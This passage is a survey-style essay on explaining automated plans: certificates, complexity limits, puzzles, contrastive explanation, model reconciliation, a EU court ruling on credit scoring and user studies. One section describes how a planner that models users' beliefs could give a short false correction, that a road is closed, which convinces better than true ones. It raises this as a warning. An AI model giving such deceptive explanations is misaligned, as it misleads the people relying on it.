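Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert showed how to do this for tasks that have no plan in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (2017). The certificate describes a set of states that contains the starting state, contains no goal state, and has no action leading out of it. If all three properties hold, the goal can't be reached. The planner describes the set with a logical formula or a diagram, in a form that lets a separate program check the properties without listing the set's members. In the researchers' experiments, the overhead of producing certificates was tolerable and checking them was practical.

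*Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Esther Mugdan, Remo Christen and Salomé Eriksson, 2023) extends the approach to the claim that a plan has the lowest possible cost. One way to see the connection is to add a budget of 7 to the driver's task of reaching G. If the costs are whole numbers, a certificate that this new task has no plan also proves that no route to G costs less than 8.

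Such certificates are valuable even if nobody reads them. A planner with a programming error may return a wrong answer with a log that looks flawless, and an independent check of the certificate can expose the error. But a person who watches the check succeed learns little except that the answer is right. The three properties are easy to grasp, but the particular set may be a formula with thousands of terms, none of which corresponds to anything a driver or engineer has a word for. Fox and colleagues say that proving no plan exists "is not yet explaining why", and that it is extremely challenging to turn an exhaustive search into a short, clear argument.

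### What complexity theory shows

Perhaps better methods could always find a short certificate. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives a conditional answer. Here "short" means that the length of the certificate grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Three classes of yes-or-no questions matter:

- **NP** contains the questions whose "yes" answers always have a short certificate that a machine can check quickly.
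- **PSPACE** contains those a machine can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **EXPTIME** contains those a machine can answer in exponential time.

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a planning task has a plan is *PSPACE-complete*, which means that this problem is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be translated into it. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position in chess, generalized to boards of any size, is EXPTIME-complete in the same sense.

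If every solvable planning task had a short, quickly checkable certificate, planning would belong to NP. Every problem in PSPACE can be translated into planning, so NP would then equal PSPACE. (A plan doesn't always serve as a short certificate, because even the shortest plan can be exponentially long.) Short certificates for every unsolvable task would have the same consequence, because swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of a PSPACE problem gives another PSPACE problem. If every won position in generalized chess had a short, quickly checkable certificate, all of EXPTIME would lie within NP.

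The difficulty remains even for tasks with short plans. A better plan would then be a short certificate that the chosen plan isn't the best, but the claim that no better plan exists is still a claim about every candidate. Short certificates for all such claims would make NP equal to coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. The same condition appears in logic. As *Proof complexity* records, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow observed in 1979 that some proof system has short proofs for every logical truth if and only if NP = coNP.

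Most complexity theorists expect these equalities to be false, but nobody has proved them false. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that none of them brings the related P versus NP question closer to an answer.

If a person could read a reason for a choice and fully check it in reasonable time, a machine could check it too, so the written reason would be a short certificate. A choice with no short certificate therefore has no reason that a person could check in this way. But even when a short certificate exists, it may be useless as an explanation.

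These results concern the hardest cases in an infinite family, and a delivery company may never meet one. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, similarly notes that existing tools can solve many practical instances of NP-complete problems or approximate them well. The theorem about chess covers boards of any size, so it doesn't settle whether the best moves in ordinary chess, which has a single board of fixed size, have short reasons.

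It is also possible to be confident in an answer without a written certificate. The theorem IP = PSPACE guarantees that a checker with little computing power can confirm the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE by putting random questions to a far more powerful prover, with only a tiny chance of being fooled. This exchange gives excellent grounds for believing the answer but may not show why it is true.

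None of these arguments depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption that researchers used for decades to estimate how hard problems are. AI models refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, but this does not affect the arguments here.

### When structure shortens the reason

The fifteen puzzle is a square tray with fifteen numbered tiles and one blank space. If someone lifts out tiles 14 and 15 and swaps them, sliding the tiles cannot restore the original order. A program could establish this by trying all 10.5 trillion or so arrangements that sliding can reach. A person can prove it on paper by coloring the squares of the tray like a chessboard. Each slide exchanges the blank with a tile and moves the blank to a square of the other color, so returning the blank to its original square takes an even number of exchanges. Swapping 14 and 15 is a single exchange, and no rearrangement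 can be produced by both an odd and an even number of exchanges.

This argument has the same form as the certificates of Eriksson and colleagues. Its set consists of the arrangements in which the number of exchanges, odd or even, matches the color under the blank. It contains the starting arrangement but not the goal, and no slide leads out of it. Unlike the sets in those certificates, this one has a description that a person can hold in mind. So a certificate can also be an explanation, if its set has a description that people can use.

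Subgoals can also explain a solution when a full record of its moves does not. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and most people would not understand it from reading the log. But before the largest disk can move to its final peg, all the smaller disks must be on the spare peg. They must then all move again, on top of the largest disk. The shortest solution for n disks therefore takes twice as many moves as the one for n − 1 disks, plus one. These subgoals explain why the solution works and why no shorter one exists.

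Subgoals can make a solution easier to explain, but they rarely show that it is the best one. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and Tomas Rokicki and colleagues established in 2010 that every one of them can be solved in 20 turns or fewer. This took about 35 years of processor time, and the result doesn't explain why a particular 20-turn solution uses the turns it does. Beginners solve the cube one layer at a time, which can easily take 100 turns, but they can say what each group of turns is for. Their reason is shorter partly because it supports a weaker claim, that the solution works rather than that no shorter one exists. The readable strategies for chess endings likewise gave up the fastest win to be easier to explain.

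Connect Four is a stronger challenge to the idea that the reasons for a choice must grow with the number of alternatives. Two players drop disks into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. The game has about 4.5 trillion positions. Victor Allis analyzed it in *A Knowledge-Based Approach of Connect-Four* (1988) with a program called VICTOR, which used nine strategic rules, each proven correct.

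Under the simplest rule, *claimeven*, the second player replies directly above the opponent's disk. Each column has six squares, so there is always room, and the second player ends up with every square in rows 2, 4 and 6. The first player then can't complete a vertical or diagonal line, since any four consecutive rows include an even one, and can't complete a horizontal line in an even row. This rule blocks 57 of the 69 possible lines of four. The remaining 12 are the horizontal lines in rows 1, 3 and 5, and the second player needs other rules to stop those. For instance, if two squares are available, the second player can wait until the opponent takes one and then take the other.

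Allis found that rules of this kind guarantee the second player at least a draw on every board with an even number of rows and either six columns, or seven if the first player doesn't start in the middle. The boards can be any even height, so a player can learn a few rules that cover infinitely many games. These rules are a counterexample to the claim that the reason for a good choice must always be as long as the search for it.

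On the standard board, however, the first player can win by starting in the middle. Allis had to combine the rules with a large search to show this, and VICTOR needed a database of about half a million positions to play the win against opponents in real time. The rules explain why the second player can hold so many positions, but they don't give a comparably short explanation of how the first player wins.

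In each example, the short reason came from an idea about the problem: colored squares, the largest disk, control of the even rows. A program can reach the answer without the idea, as with zugzwang and the endgame tables, and people may find the idea only afterwards.

### A proof that machines checked before people understood it

This happened over a few weeks when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "x or y or not z". With n variables, trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than 0, so a better method can only reduce the exponent by a constant factor.

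On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that does better. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the exponent in its running time is proportional to n log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below cn for any c. The announcement included a proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

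On October 16, an Anthropic model found an algorithm using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. The online record for the resulting paper, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), lists a Lean formalization and carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". A machine had therefore checked the whole proof before people understood all of it. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from late September, describes a long-standing norm that authors should understand the arguments they publish.

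Even with machine checking, people still had some work to do. A week before the announcement, Gasarch (2026) warned in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that somebody has to translate a theorem into Lean, and that a mistake in the translation could lead Lean to verify a different theorem. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the Lean statement the day after the announcement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result.

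Szeider also worked out that the algorithm tries every possibility for any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with over 39,000 digits. No computer could store an input large enough to make it do anything else. The OpenAI paper doesn't mention this, though it follows from settings printed there. Any reader could have found it, but someone had to think of the question and do the calculation. A programmer who knew only that the proof was correct might reasonably have expected a faster program.

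A formal proof can also be a poor explanation because it has to spell out steps that no reader needs. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Lance Fortnow describes a step that is very complicated to formalize, though it was so obvious that he left it out of the proof on paper. The step is that combining a few quick computations with simple bit operations is still quick. The length of a formal passage is therefore a bad guide to where the important idea is.

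By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs written for simplicity rather than the best bounds. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's version to anyone who wanted to understand the argument. In November, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026) outlined the disproof on a general blog, following a post on what the hypothesis meant for puzzles. Writing a simpler proof is a much harder test of understanding than confirming each line of an existing one, and some experts passed it within two days. They worked from open papers, so the complete record probably helped them a great deal.

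Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass needed longer, and a month after the announcements they posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reproduces their statement on the use of AI, in which they say that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions, but that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own.

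## Explanations that depend on what the user believes and asks

How to make a proof clearer depends on who will read it, but a planner's log is the same for every reader. A programmer who suspects a bug and a driver who has always gone through A get the same table of four steps, although the programmer wants to know whether the planner followed its rule and the driver wants to know what is wrong with the usual route. Many planning researchers therefore treat explanation as a separate computation that starts once there is a plan and takes the user's question, beliefs or reasoning ability as an extra input.

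Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a person may not accept a good plan. The person may have a correct model of the task but be unable to work out the best plan from it, or may reason well from an incorrect model. If the user's model and reasoning both match the planner's, the plan needs no explanation.

### Answering "why not A?"

Suppose the driver asks, "Why not go through A?" The question names the alternative the driver has in mind, which researchers call the *foil*. The planner adds the rule "the route must pass through A", solves the task again and gets S-A-G, with a cost of 11. The original route has a cost of 8, so the contrastive explanation is that going through A would add 3.

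The log contained the figure of 11 only by luck. If the estimate at A had been 7, the planner would never have examined A, and even a complete log would not have contained the cost of going that way. Answering a reasonable question about a choice can therefore require a search that the planner never made.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turn this into a general procedure. Their software translates the user's question into a constraint φ, adds it to the planning problem Π to get a restricted problem Π × φ, runs the planner again and shows the two plans together. By definition, every plan for Π × φ is also a plan for Π, so a restriction can never improve the best possible plan. If the second plan is better than the first by the planner's measure, the first wasn't optimal, and the user's question has led to a better plan.

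To find out which constraints they needed, the researchers showed 15 people from outside the field three animated plans: a family crossing a river, trucks and planes delivering packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote 168 questions, and 151 of them fit one of seven forms.

| The user asks why... | The new plan must... | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| action A is in the plan | leave A out | 75 |
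| the plan uses A and not B in a certain state | use B in that state | 35 |
| A is not in the plan | include A | 17 |
| A and B come in this order | reverse the order | 10 |
| A happens outside a certain period | use A only within that period | 6 |
| A happens at this time | move A earlier or later by a given amount | 6 |
| A doesn't happen within a certain period | include A within that period | 2 |

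Krarup and colleagues conclude that about 90 percent of the questions were contrastive. That is a generous reading, because only the 35 questions in the second row named another action to use instead. In the largest group, people asked why an action was there, and when they named no alternative, the researchers added "rather than not being there". The instructions for two of the three videos also limited people to questions about the plan's decisions. But the first video had no such limit, and 65 of its 67 questions were "why" questions and none were "how" questions, so hardly anyone wanted the search log.

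The participants knew the tasks well, and people who know them less well may ask different questions. When a planner took over part of a drilling operation, its users at first asked general questions to check that its model was correct. They asked about particular actions only once they trusted it.

### What the comparison leaves out

The same paper's running example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, move two pallets among six shelves. The robots can't be in the same place at the same time. In the best plan, which takes about 20 units of time, Jerry carries both pallets and Tom prepares the shelves. Tom then drives to shelf 2, where there is nothing to do.

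A user who asks why the plan includes that drive would get a second plan without it, which can't be any faster, with the differences in the actions highlighted. The drive is there because Jerry has to unload at shelf 1 and Tom is in the way. But the interface doesn't show how the actions depend on each other or how each affects the total time, so the user has to work that out from the two plans. Similarly, the road answer, "11 against 8", is correct but doesn't single out the expensive road from A to G.

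The comparison also depends on how well the planner searches. Krarup and colleagues assume that their planner may miss good plans, or all plans, because its time and memory are limited. Suppose a larger map had a route through A that cost 7, and the planner failed to find it both times. The driver would still see 11 against 8 and might give up a good idea. If the planner finds no plan that satisfies the constraint, the software reports the failure and leaves the user to interpret it.

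Many explanation programs read an action's purpose directly from the plan, using *causal links*. A link (A₁, e, A₂) means that action A₁ makes the fact e true, that A₂ requires e, and that nothing in between makes e false. Lindner and Olz (2022), in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, show how this can go wrong. A robot has to serve a coke from the fridge and make sure there is always coke in the fridge, which has room for only one. It serves the coke and then refills the fridge. Refilling requires an empty fridge, so there is a link from serving to refilling. The usual wording turns this correct link into "the robot serves coke to later refill the fridge", which gets the purpose backwards.

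Lindner and Olz fix this with a what-if test. A fact *demands* an action if the rest of the plan could have reached the goal without that action had the fact been false at that point. The empty fridge demands the refill because, if there had still been coke in it, the robot could have reached its goal without refilling it. So even a simple question about what an action is for may have to be answered by describing a situation that never occurred.

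### Correcting the user's map

Comparing the costs of two routes helps only a driver who accepts the planner's figures. A driver who thinks that the road from A to G costs 5 expects the planner to choose S-A-G, at a total cost of 7. To this driver, "11 against 8" looks like an arithmetic mistake. Telling the driver that the road from A to G costs 9 would clear up the confusion.

Model reconciliation finds such facts by comparing two models of the same task. The agent's model, Π, is the one the planner used. The user's model, Πᴴ, contains what the user believes about the starting state, the goal, and the available actions and their costs. An explanation is a set of corrections, E, each of which replaces something in Πᴴ with its counterpart in Π. After the corrections, the planner's plan must be optimal in the user's model too. In the original version, which Chakraborti and colleagues describe,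 a program searches for the smallest such set. This driver needs only one correction, which raises S-A-G from 7 to 11 and makes S-B-G, at 8, the best route.

If the user has several wrong beliefs, it matters which ones the program corrects. Another driver knows the road from S to B costs 4 but is wrong about the other three roads. This driver thinks S to A costs 6 (it costs 2), A to G costs 5 (it costs 9) and B to G costs 8 (it costs 4).

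| Roads corrected | S-A-G | S-B-G | Route the driver now expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 12 | through A |
| S to A | 7 | 12 | through A |
| A to G | 15 | 12 | through B |
| B to G | 11 | 8 | through B |
| S to A, A to G | 11 | 12 | through A |
| S to A, B to G | 7 | 8 | through A |
| A to G, B to G | 15 | 8 | through B |
| All three | 11 | 8 | through B |

An explanation is *complete* if the plan is optimal in the user's corrected model. This holds in the four rows where the driver expects to go through B. An explanation is *minimal* if no smaller set of corrections is complete. Correcting either A to G or B to G is enough, so there are two minimal explanations here. Both fit the definition equally well, although Chakraborti and colleagues cite a study in which users valued such formally equivalent corrections differently.

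An explanation is *monotonic* if it stays complete whatever other true corrections the user receives later. Neither of the minimal explanations is monotonic. Suppose the driver learns the true cost of A to G and accepts the plan, then discovers that S to A costs only 2. The route through A looks better again, at 11 against 12, so the planner seems to have been wrong. The smallest monotonic explanation corrects the costs of both A to G and B to G.

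Finding an explanation can be harder than finding the plan. If the two models differ in k facts, there are 2ᵏ possible sets of corrections, or over a million for 20 facts. For each set it tries, the program has to prove that no other plan is better in the corrected model, and even one such proof takes a lot of computation.

The method corrects the user's beliefs but never the planner's map. That is a problem if the driver knows about the spring flood on the road from B to G and the map doesn't show it. By the definition, the right explanation is still "the road from B to G is open and costs 4". A driver who accepts this will run into the flood, but one who rejects it has found the mistake in the map much faster than by reading the log. Such explanations can therefore help people catch errors, provided that they can reject a correction. The procedure of Krarup and colleagues allows this. They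 don't assume that the planner's model is correct, and the user may end the exchange by choosing their own plan.

### The robot without a whisk

Some users have the right beliefs but can't follow the reasoning. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025), in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, give the example of a user who asks a robot chef for a cake and is told that it can't bake one. The planner had searched a detailed model of the task, which included limits on the robot's movements and the chance of slipping, and found no plan. Showing the user the search tree or the whole model would hardly explain the failure.

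The researchers' program simplifies the model instead. It removes the chance of slipping and the limits on movement, and the robot still can't make the cake because mixing batter requires a whisk, which it doesn't have. The user sees only this simplified model and an imagined attempt that fails at the mixing step. Sreedharan and colleagues call the imagined attempt an *explanatory witness*. In general, the program looks for the model that takes the user the least effort to reason about and in which the claim still holds. Here, the claim is that the chance of getting a cake is zero. Since the program can't observe the user's effort, it uses a stand-in measure.

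The simplified model is false, because real robots slip, but here it supports a true conclusion. A robot that never slips and can move freely could do everything the real one can, so if it can't bake the cake, neither can the real one. The explanation also works as an unsolvability certificate that a cook can read. It shows that from any state with no whisk, no batter and no cake, every action leads to another such state.

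Users might still take the explanation to mean that a whisk is all the robot needs, when it shows only that the missing whisk is enough to prevent the cake. If there is no flour either, the user may buy a whisk and get another refusal. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a more suitable answer for this user, called an *excuse*. An excuse is a set of changes to the starting situation that makes the task solvable, so it would have to include both the whisk and the flour.

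### Wrong guesses, short lies and missing words

Early work on model reconciliation assumed that the program already had an accurate model of the user's beliefs. In practice the program has to infer those beliefs, and if it infers them wrongly, it may offer a true fact that explains nothing. A driver who avoids B because of an imaginary toll gains nothing from hearing what the road from A to G costs. Contrastive explanation avoids some of this inference because the user asks the questions. But the user then has to know what to ask, and someone who has never heard of the flood has no reason to ask about the road from B to G.

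Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, compare explanation to a physician's account of a diagnosis, which differs for a patient and a colleague. They also warn that a system able to model people's beliefs can use the same ability to deceive them. For example, it takes two true corrections to permanently convince the driver with three wrong beliefs. A single false one, that the road from A to G is closed, would also convince the driver, and no later fact about the other roads could change that. If a designer rewards explanations only for being short and convincing, the false correction will score higher than the two true ones.

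Even a true explanation can leave the user badly informed. After hearing only the true cost of A to G, the same driver agrees with the planner's choice but still has two wrong beliefs, and expects the trip to cost 12 when it will cost 8. The smallest explanation that gets users to agree with a plan may not be enough for them to predict its results, so the number who accept a plan after an explanation is a poor measure of how well they understand it.

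All these methods also need a vocabulary that the user and the program share. Krarup and colleagues, for example, require both to use the same names for actions, objects and facts. That is easy with roads and whisks, but in chess endings the useful concepts are missing. An endgame table can answer any "why not this move?" question immediately, but a master who asked many of them would learn only that the other moves win more slowly or not at all. Learned systems can add to the difficulty because, as Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati point out, many of them develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human vocabulary.

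### A general field of explained decisions

Researchers who explain plans, learned behavior and robots have mostly worked separately. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) argue that these researchers should treat their work as one problem, explaining a series of choices that affect one another. Much of the best-known research on explainable AI dealt with single decisions, such as classifying an image. Its methods can show which features of a situation led a trained system to pick an action, but not how the action serves a longer-term aim or how the system plans to handle its consequences.

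According to Baier and colleagues, every method they surveyed could in principle work in the neighboring areas, but few researchers have tried. Very little work has applied model reconciliation to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience. Reinforcement learning researchers have put much effort into summarizing a system's behavior for people. Planning researchers have done less, even though a plan can have thousands of steps.

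Such transfers won't always be easy, because restricting or correcting a model requires an explicit model, and many trained systems don't have one. Someone would first have to build or learn a model of the task, and the explanations would be only as accurate as that model. Baier and colleagues also ask how a system should account for events its model didn't capture, and how it should explain a change of plan.

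### Whether an algorithm explains a credit decision

In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether handing over an algorithm counts as explaining its result. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

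According to the CJEU's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the agency sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK could understand her profile, and so challenge it, only if she had the mathematical formula and knew how the agency had arrived at the values in it. According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), an opinion written to advise the CJEU, the expert said she also needed the data the agency had used, an intelligible explanation of every value, and at least 25 comparable cases so that someone could check all this.

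The CJEU set a different standard. The data law website datenrecht.ch gives the main passages of the judgment in translation. In paragraph 59 the Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court states that merely communicating an algorithm "does not constitute a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". The agency has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The complexity of the steps doesn't excuse it from this duty. In paragraph 62 the Court adds that, for a profile like CK's, it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a contrastive explanation.

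The Court based this standard on the purpose of the information. People have a right to state their view and contest an automated decision, and they can't use that right if all they have is a formula they can't follow. The formula is still useful to an authority, which can use it to check whether the explanation matches what the software did. In CK's case there was good reason to doubt that it did, and a short explanation could not have settled the matter. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a legal blog, points out that consumers therefore still can't insist on getting such details directly.

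What-if answers also have weaknesses. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) considers a loan applicant whose bank tells her which changes would have led to approval. She assumes the advice will still hold once she has made the changes, but by then she is two years older, and the advice may no longer hold if the model is complex.

An answer can also be accurate and stable but of little use to the person receiving it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on a point that legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made in 2017, that an accurate account of what drove a decision isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object. If the agency had told CK that she would have passed with a different date of birth, she could not have changed that date, though she might have had good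 grounds to object to its use.

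## What experiments on explained plans measured

Experiments can show whether an explanation helps the person who gets it, but much depends on what the researchers measure. After the driver hears that going through A costs 11 and going through B costs 8, a researcher can ask whether the driver now understands the planner, which measures *felt understanding*. A stricter test is to ask whether the planner's route is the best one on this map and mark the answer right or wrong. An even stricter test is to give the driver a new map and ask them to predict the route, or to find a road with the wrong cost.

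People who do well on one of these tests may do badly on another, as happened in the experiments on apartment prices. Oversight depends mostly on how well people handle new cases, because future plans that go wrong will be ones that nobody has explained yet.

### How people explain plans themselves

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, first looked at the explanations people give when they know something their listener doesn't. They had 22 students play a robot on a search-and-rescue mission in a damaged building. The robot had an accurate map, but its teammate's was outdated. For each of 12 routes, the student had to mark corrections on the teammate's map, such as rubble in a corridor, to convince the teammate that the route would work and was the best available.

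Twelve of the students received no further instructions, and they mostly marked every difference between the two maps, relevant or not. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimal explanations in the model reconciliation sense. So people can produce such explanations, but they tend to disclose everything when nobody asks them to be brief. Marking every difference took little effort here, since the maps differed in only a few places and there was no time limit.

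The students were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written notes. Some wrote contrastive explanations without prompting, comparing the route with another that the teammate might have expected.

Brandão, Canal and colleagues, in *How experts explain motion planner output*, surveyed specialists in motion planning online. Motion planning works out how a robot can move from one position to another without hitting anything. The 29 respondents who qualified had a median of four years' experience. To find out why a planner had failed, many of them would change the problem, for instance by removing a constraint, and run the planner again. They also mentioned reading the code, which can expose a bug, and examining the search tree, which can show that the planner wrongly cut off a branch. The planner's own record is therefore useful to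 people who suspect a fault in the program, but for other questions the experts often wanted a new run.

The questionnaire also asked the experts to criticize four explanations generated by simple programs. One was that the planner had missed a better path because it needed more than 30 seconds of computing time to find it. Three experts wanted to know why that path took so long to find, and one wrote that running time is "usually a symptom, not a cause". Another explanation was that the limits on speed, target position and collisions could not all hold at once, and three experts asked why they conflicted. These experts wanted more depth, but how much depth an explanation needs depends on the reader. One expert thought a plain comparison of costs would help a new user but was trivial to a specialist. Brandão and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations improved anyone's understanding.

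### Asking people whether they understand

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw three 10-by-10 grid maps, with a robot's route marked on each. Every route came in seven versions, six with different explanations and one with none. Participants rated on a five-point scale how well they understood the information and how much they trusted it.

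People gave higher ratings for understanding to "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route" than to the same sentence without the reason. Another comparison was between a list of every move on the route and a shorter list of only the moves at critical squares, where the choice of direction affects the result. People spent less time on the shorter list but rated their understanding lower. When they had to choose, 58 percent preferred the full list and 26 percent the shorter one.

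The short list showed readers that every decision it left out led to an equally good route, whereas a reader of the full list could follow the robot from start to finish without learning which turns mattered. Participants therefore gave higher ratings to the more complete record than to the one that revealed more about what the result depended on. People with the full list might also have answered questions about the route better, but the researchers didn't ask them any. Combining the short list with reasons didn't raise understanding as the researchers had predicted, although they still say in their summary that contrastive explanations increase understanding overall.

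Krarup and colleagues measured satisfaction in a second study, using the warehouse plan with the robots Tom and Jerry. Twenty volunteers, including engineers, software developers and researchers, questioned the plan for as long as they found it useful. After each question, they saw the original plan next to the new one the planner had made in reply. For ten of them, the software also highlighted the differences and the costs. These ten asked an average of 5.1 questions, compared with 3.7 for the others. The volunteers also responded to statements about, among other things, how satisfying the explanations were. The median response was 4 out of 5 among those who saw the highlighting and 3 among the others.

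The reported odds of such a difference arising by chance, about one in ten million, seem too low for a study of 20 people. They probably come from treating each person's answers to several statements as independent. A difference in satisfaction is still plausible, but the study doesn't show that the highlighting helped anyone work out why Tom drives to shelf 2. Some volunteers in the better-equipped group noticed that this kind of reason was missing. One expected a good explanation to give "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

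### Marking people's answers

In their second experiment, Chakraborti and colleagues tested the map corrections on 27 people, who played the human commander. Each player got 12 maps that might be out of date. The robot proposed a route, and the player had to say whether it was the best one or merely one that worked. Players gained 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could give up 5 points for an explanation, or pass and lose nothing. The rules also set a 400-point penalty for accepting a route the robot couldn't follow, but only to discourage guessing. The game contained no such routes, so the experiment didn't test whether people can spot a plan that won't work.

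Players who bought an explanation mostly answered correctly. Some explanations gave all the differences between the maps, others gave the smallest sufficient set, and a third kind gave only corrections about the robot's own actions. On a few maps, the third kind proved that the route worked but not that it was the best. The researchers counted "it works" as the right answer there, and players generally gave it, even though the route was the robot's best. This is good evidence that they reasoned from the corrections and didn't just trust the robot. How much the corrections helped is unknown, because there was no comparison group without them.

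A robot can also avoid explaining by taking the route that already looks best on the commander's map. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) reports that in the same game such routes had an average cost of 16, against 5.5 for the robot's best routes. Players still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The researchers attribute this to cautious play and the effort of checking a route. The payment scheme may have contributed, since a player who bought an explanation for all 12 maps and answered every question correctly would finish with 540 points, exactly enough for the top bonus.

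The clearest measured benefit comes from a randomized trial in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025). The trial used a software agent that had learned by trial and error to make coffee in a simple video-game world, following odd recipes that could include lava. The researchers deliberately trained the agent so narrowly that any change would disrupt its behavior, then removed, moved or blocked an object. Seventy people watched videos of the agent failing and looked at four snapshots from each video. They were asked to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to that object, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

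For 37 of the 70, each snapshot came with a second picture showing what the world would have had to look like for the agent to act correctly.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with the extra pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 10 of 37 | 1 of 33 |
| Moved a necessary object | 32 of 37 | 11 of 33 |
| Blocked a necessary object | 23 of 37 | 9 of 33 |
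| Removed a necessary object | 31 of 37 | 14 of 33 |

Overall, people got 65 percent of answers right with the pictures and 27 percent without, and the two groups took about the same time. As with the flooded road, the agent's expectations no longer matched the world, and people who could see both found the mismatch more often. The researchers had made this easier by picking out the moment when the agent went wrong, and the extra picture turned much of the task into spotting the difference. Singh and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that users could now change the surroundings to get the behavior they want. The people with the pictures also reported more trust in the agent, although it had failed in all four videos.

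*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which thirty people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Some plans came from a conventional planner and were always correct. Others came from the language model GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of these to be wrong. Each person judged two plans of each kind. On average, people classified 1.52 of the two GPT-4o plans correctly without an explanation and 1.76 with one, but their trust in the planner hardly changed.

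This result is weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors when they have to judge a plan themselves. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each one told the participant whether the plan was right, for example that it was wrong because the robot had forgotten to move a ball. Participants read the explanation before deciding and could have scored perfectly by believing it, but they still got about one plan in eight wrong.

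In another part of the study, participants could pick a step from which GPT-4o would rewrite its plan. Their trust was higher than with the basic version (4.45 against 3.85 on a seven-point scale), and their accuracy was lower (1.38 against 1.52). Neither difference was statistically significant, so both may be due to chance. If the differences are real, being able to revise the plan increased people's trust while making them less accurate.

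### Do explanations lead to better plans?

A user who doesn't yet know what to ask for may care more about finding a better plan than about judging one. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes a tool built for this purpose. The user lists properties that a plan should have, such as "the blue truck visits the cafe", and the tool finds which of them exclude each other. In the paper's example, two trucks with little fuel have to deliver five packages. If the user asks why the blue truck doesn't visit the cafe, the answer is that if it did, package 3 would go undelivered or have to travel in a different truck from package 2.

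Six planning researchers from the university group that built the tool tried it with and without these answers. Each property was worth points, so better plans scored higher. Eifler and Hoffmann call the outcome encouraging, but a test on six colleagues who already knew the method can't show much about other users. A larger 2022 study by Eifler and others found such explanations more effective than none.

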